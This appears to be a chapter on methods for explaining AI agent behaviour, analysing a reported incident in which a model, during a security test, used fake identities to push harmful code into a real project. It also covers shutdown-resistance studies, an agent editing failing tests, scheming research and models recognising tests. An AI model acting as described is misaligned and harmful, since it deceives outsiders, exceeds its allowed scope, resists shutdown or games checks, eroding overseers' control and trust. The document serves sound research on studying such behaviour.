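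The same rule applies to the claim that the agents were playing. Another language model scored the transcripts for signs of play, including make-believe and activity for its own sake. But the transcripts included the agents' own commentary, and a model trained on human writing can describe almost anything as a game. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), which reports on 18 runs in which agents had no task, concludes that training on human text more plausibly explains those agents' self-reflective writing than real self-awareness does. Cloos and colleagues leave open whether their agents enjoyed anything. Their evidence of learning is much stronger, because it is based on how many towers the agents could build afterwards.

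Researchers don't need to avoid animal terms altogether. But Rahwan and colleagues warn that machines may have forms of intelligence unlike those of any animal, and researchers who look only for familiar abilities could miss them. It is safer to record what an agent did in plain terms first, and to use words such as "play" and "rest" only in a separate, clearly labelled interpretation.

### What has come of the proposal

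Since 2019, machine behaviour has gained some of the institutions of an academic field. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Humans and Machines* describes a research centre in Berlin that focuses mainly on the subject. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) extended the proposal to language-model agents, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the 2019 paper to introduce the study of their behaviour. *Machine Behavior*, a list of Rahwan's writings, includes a 2026 paper on language models contaminating online studies of human behaviour, a problem that hardly existed when the field began.

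The field is far from mature. In 2026, Cherep and colleagues were still calling for dedicated workshops and for environments in which researchers can change one factor at a time. Rahwan and colleagues noted in 2019 that function and evolution received less attention than mechanism and development. That imbalance will be hard to correct because explaining why a behaviour persists from one model to the next usually requires records of training and product decisions that companies keep private.

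## Finding out why a system acted as it did

People often learn about an AI agent's most alarming behaviour from a single run, and one act usually fits several explanations. When the shop's coding agent edited two failing tests, for example, its goal may have been to make them pass. It may have read "please fix it" as permission to change any file. Perhaps the job resembled training text about a careless programmer, and the model was playing that part. It may have thought the shop was an exercise with no real customers. Or the edit may have happened by chance, because the software draws each fragment of a model's output at random.

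These explanations predict different things if an investigator changes one feature of the situation and runs the job again:

| Explanation | What the investigator changes | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: it wants passing tests | Tells it that nobody will run the tests again | It leaves the tests alone |
| Misread instruction | States that the test files are off limits | It leaves the tests alone |
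| Role-play | Removes whatever made the job resemble a story | It edits the tests less often |
| Belief that this is an exercise | Gives it good evidence that real customers will pay the new totals | It edits the tests less often, or asks first |
| Chance | Nothing | It usually does something else |

One such experiment rarely shows why an agent acted as it did. A ban on editing tests would also stop an agent that wants the tests to pass but cares more about obeying. An agent that is playing a role may treat the news about real customers as another detail of the story. Investigators therefore need to try several changes, one at a time, and rerun each one enough times to distinguish a real effect from chance. Even then, some goals will fit all the results equally well (underdetermination).

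### An attack on a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to explain a serious case of this kind. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project unrelated to the challenge, using false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

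Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. Some of the instructions were also faulty. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), these instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In the worst run, the model first tried permitted methods and failed.

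During its attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. This suggests that it acted as it did because it falsely believed the scenario was fictional. In August, AISI's researchers still didn't know how far the agent had believed this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The source of a false belief was clearer in four other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real systems after their instructions wrongly described their environment as a simulation without internet access.

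### Replaying the run

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested the false-belief explanation by replaying the worst run. They started with a summary of the run up to just before the model submitted the harmful code, similar to the summaries a scaffold makes during a long job. They edited the summary and let the model continue from there. Another program made up realistic results for each action, so nothing reached the internet.

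The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim" that could have misled the model, so the researchers replaced them with neutral ones in every replay. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the challenge and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. They also asked the model directly, outside the replayed task, whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the challenge.

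With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked, or prepared to attack, in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays.

Most of the other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person.

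Anthropic ran its own replays and got results that seem to conflict with AISI's. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the run. This fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a warning about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. In replays that started after the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of cases, and in 5% when the record was edited to show that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model has a kind of "momentum".

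Timing probably explains much of the difference, because AISI's replays also began late, when the harmful code was ready to submit. But Anthropic's early replays changed what the model had apparently thought, whereas AISI changed the facts in the model's notes. A worry may affect a model more when it appears in the model's own reasoning. Adding AISI's clarifications early in the run would help separate the effect of timing from the effect of what was changed.

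### Which explanations survive

Chance is the weakest of the five explanations, because the act recurs in 83% of early replays. This model tends to act this way in this situation, although only some of the original runs reached that situation.

A sincere belief that the maintainer was fictional also explains the attacks poorly, since evidence against it should have reduced them. The model might have answered the direct question correctly but stopped taking that answer into account while it worked. Järviniemi and colleagues checked for something like this by asking about the maintainer after every turn of the replays with 16 clarifications. As the work went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing it had found supported this. At least in the replays, the false belief seems to have grown during the attack, so it is unlikely to have been the original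 cause.

The faulty instructions help to explain why the model looked for another way in, but not why it chose that one. In a separate evaluation, the researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges with clearly specified targets, and Mythos 5 still tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. However, an explicit ban cut the attacks from all 25 replays to 3, after 16 factual clarifications had made no difference. The instructions could therefore still be part of the explanation, since the model may have treated any method that nobody had ruled out as permitted, even one it could recognise as harmful.

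Role-play also remains a possible explanation, and it predicts the most puzzling result. A model that plays a determined hacker during the challenge and an honest assistant when questioned would attack and also describe the attack as harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest something close to this, that the model's training in good conduct may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't confirm it without details of that training.

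The best-supported explanation is that the model was trying to complete the task. When Mythos 5 didn't go through with an attack in the 100 challenges, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles. Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. The behavior in the replays can be explained without assuming a wish to hurt anyone. But some of the clarifications made the attack less likely to work, because they stated that the maintainer had no connection with the challenge, so an agent that calculated carefully would have had two reasons to stop. The model's behavior looks more like a crude tendency to keep going, which Anthropic calls "momentum". A more direct test would be to open a permitted route to the data during the attack and see whether the model takes it.

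### The charge of motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it tended to reach whichever conclusion let it continue. They list 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 took the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, but the year was in fact 2026. Another argument was that no responsible designer would let a challenge depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. This assumes that the attack was part of the challenge.

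All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was in fact real, so a model arguing for that had good arguments available and less need of bad ones. A fairer comparison would include a case where the maintainer was simulated and believing otherwise helped the model to finish. If the model then produced bad arguments that the maintainer was real, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

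Järviniemi and colleagues argue more convincingly against simple incompetence by noting that Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. They describe their evidence about the role of training as relatively indirect.

Anthropic called the use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty" and, according to Bot Mutiny, had seen no comparable manipulation of real people in earlier incidents or internal tests. It judged the model somewhat less harshly for exceeding its task, because the model had tried permitted methods first and the faulty set-up made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed with them. These judgements are about how bad the conduct was, and they are compatible with several explanations of its cause.

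### The dispute over shutdown

An earlier dispute was also about whether a clear instruction would change a model's behaviour. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reported that three OpenAI models had interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down, despite being instructed to allow it. Codex-mini did this in 12 runs out of 100, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Many commentators inferred that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Palisade also suggested a more ordinary explanation, that training on mathematics and programming may reward models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions.

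In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued against the self-preservation reading. They argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish their tasks and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested, including o3, stopped resisting.

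Palisade's researchers then tested more models. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with shutdown even when explicitly told not to. The rate of interference reached 97% in some conditions. It depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt stated the instruction, and on whether the prompt evoked self-preservation.

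Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is strong evidence that o3 had no powerful drive to stay switched on, since a few words removed the behaviour. The later results make it unlikely that ambiguity explains every case. They still don't establish self-preservation, because a model with a strong drive to finish a task will also avoid being switched off halfway through. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by announcing the shutdown after the work is done. The effect of wording that evokes self-preservation is also ambiguous, since the model may be playing a familiar character from fiction, a machine fighting for its life.

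### Lessons from a chimp

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), also at AISI, think research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, is repeating old mistakes. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she may have named the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim, could form sentences. After studying film of Nim's lessons, he concluded that Nim had often copied what the teacher had just signed.

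Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in studies of scheming. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes. They often fail to state a clear hypothesis or include a control condition that could prove it wrong. They also describe models' behavior as "scheming" or "faking", and so assume the intention their study is supposed to establish.

Defenders of this research may reply that a single case can matter in safety work, as one collapse matters to a bridge engineer, because it proves that something can happen. That supports a claim that a model can attack an outsider, but does little to support a claim about why it did. Defenders can also point out that researchers can replay a model's run hundreds of times, whereas nobody could rerun Washoe's encounter with the swan, though this helps only if researchers do the replays. Finally, words for goals and beliefs often let researchers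 predict behaviour better than neutral descriptions do, but using such a word is justified only after it has led to successful predictions.

The investigation of Mythos 5 avoids most of these faults. It tested an anecdote with 225 replays per model, using a baseline and a graded change. Its vocabulary is easier to criticize, since "motivated reasoning" suggests a motive that the experiments didn't isolate. The quotations from the models' reasoning were also mostly picked for clarity, as the report states, so they illustrate its conclusions but add little support.

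### Reasoning, answers and internal activity

Investigators of AI systems have some evidence that Terrace lacked. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Järviniemi and colleagues could read all of it. They consider this reasoning crucial to understanding the incident, but they could not verify it. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which the model attacked. In the other attacks, the model may never have considered harm, or may have considered it without writing that down.

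Models' answers to direct questions depend on the wording. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, the gap between answers and actions remained clear in only three models, including Mythos 5. Models can also describe their own tendencies inaccurately, as Yamin and colleagues found in their medical experiments.

Probes read information from a model's internal activity, so they don't depend on what the model writes. An investigator could train one on simple cases in which a person is plainly real or plainly fictional, then apply it at each step of the attack. If the probe indicated "real" when the model had written "simulated" in its reasoning, that would be evidence against a sincere mistake. As with the maze probes, the investigator would still have to alter the activity and see whether the attack stopped.

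### What counts as strategic deception

A probe for deception is harder to build, because researchers need examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples are lacking. By strategic deception they mean systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They adapt a scale from research on animals to show what this excludes:

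- A stick insect deceives passively, since it can't stop looking like a twig.
- An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but does so by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably similar.
- A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will come to believe, and would play differently with other beliefs about the opponent.

Mythos 5's treatment of the maintainer looks most like the poker player's. According to XenoSpectrum, when a reviewer found problems in the code, the model called the problems an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them and tried to add the harmful code again. A fixed reflex would be unlikely to adapt so well to an objection. But poker players expect bluffing. If the model took the maintainer for a character in an exercise, its lies were closer to moves in a game, but whether it did is disputed.

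Smith and colleagues consider ways around the problem and expect most to meet similar difficulties. Researchers could look for lies instead of deception, but a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so they would still need to know what the model believes. They could train a model to deceive, but would then have to work out whether it had acquired a motive or only a reflex.

Whether Mythos 5 deceived its supervisors is a separate question. If its reasoning about simulated people really guided its actions, that reasoning was mistaken but not a lie, though it can do as much damage as one. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an automatic monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it seem acceptable. A developer who wants to prevent such attacks therefore has reason to worry about bad justifications, whether or not they count as deceptive.

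### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic's newer models behaved much better. They began the attack in between 0% and 13% of Anthropic's replays, and the latest, Opus 5.5, never tried to deliver harmful code in AISI's 100 challenges. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI can't tell whether the models have improved or have become better at recognising when their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so far more often.

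A little arithmetic explains why this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it doesn't. Then:

rate in tests = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 30% of the time otherwise. It misbehaves in 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of tests. A model that recognises no tests and misbehaves 3% of the time would have the same test result. In ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, the first model could misbehave ten times as often as the second.

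Researchers can estimate b from the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test only if the model would have mentioned a test whenever it noticed one. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the challenges were for, the model identified a test of conduct in 45% of its answers, but it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. The question itself may have suggested the answer, but the difference is large enough that the lack of a mention isn't reliable evidence that the model hadn't noticed.

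Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of its runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have behaved differently with a real person, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

Yet a model's statement that nothing is real does little to excuse its misbehaviour, since Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real maintainer. OpenAI also found that models stated they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is a sensible precaution, but a rate measured in simulations still shouldn't be treated as a forecast for ordinary use.

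### A checklist for claims about what a system wanted

- How many times did the system act this way, and in how many runs?
- Did anyone change one feature of the situation and run it again?
- Did a clear instruction stop the behaviour? If so, a strong and independent goal is unlikely.
- Did the behaviour continue when it no longer served the supposed goal? If so, the system probably had another goal, or none.
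- Could role-play or a false belief produce the same results?
- Does the evidence of motive come only from the system's own words?
- Did the system recognise the test, and how would anyone know if it had?
- What does the word "wanted" predict that a plain description of the behaviour doesn't?
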